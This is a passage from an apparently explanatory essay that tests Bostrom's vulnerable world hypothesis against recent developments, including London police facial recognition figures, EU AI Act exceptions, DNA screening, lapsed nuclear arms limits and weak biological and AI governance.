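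London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live facial recognition cameras had scanned about three million faces in a year and led to 962 arrests, with only ten false alerts. This rate of about one false alert per 300,000 faces is much better than the one in 10,000 required for Bostrom's scenario, in which a hundred innocent people are imprisoned for each plotter. But the cameras only checked faces against a police list. Most members of the apocalyptic residual would not be on one, and facial recognition cannot detect that someone is planning murder.

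The EU's AI Act generally forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, but allows it for certain purposes, including preventing a specific and imminent terrorist attack. This resembles Bostrom's idea of reserving the strongest powers for the gravest crimes, although the exceptions also cover searches for missing people and for suspects in other serious crimes.

States can watch far more than they could in 2019, so the gap in policing has narrowed in one sense. It is much less clear that they have become better at stopping an unknown person from preparing an unfamiliar weapon, which is what the hypothesis requires. DNA screening is more relevant to that task than facial recognition, but the American screening policy is not yet fully in force. If AI reduces the skill an attacker needs faster than governments improve their controls, the gap could widen even as surveillance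 grows.

Global governance has improved less, and on nuclear weapons it has weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it gives the organisation no power to order countries to change their policies. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

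The most effective international controls on AI so far depend on access to markets. An American company must obey the EU's rules if it wants European customers, even though the United States never signed a treaty accepting them. Market access gives the European Commission no leverage over a government that builds AI for its own use, and the EU's AI Act exempts military AI.
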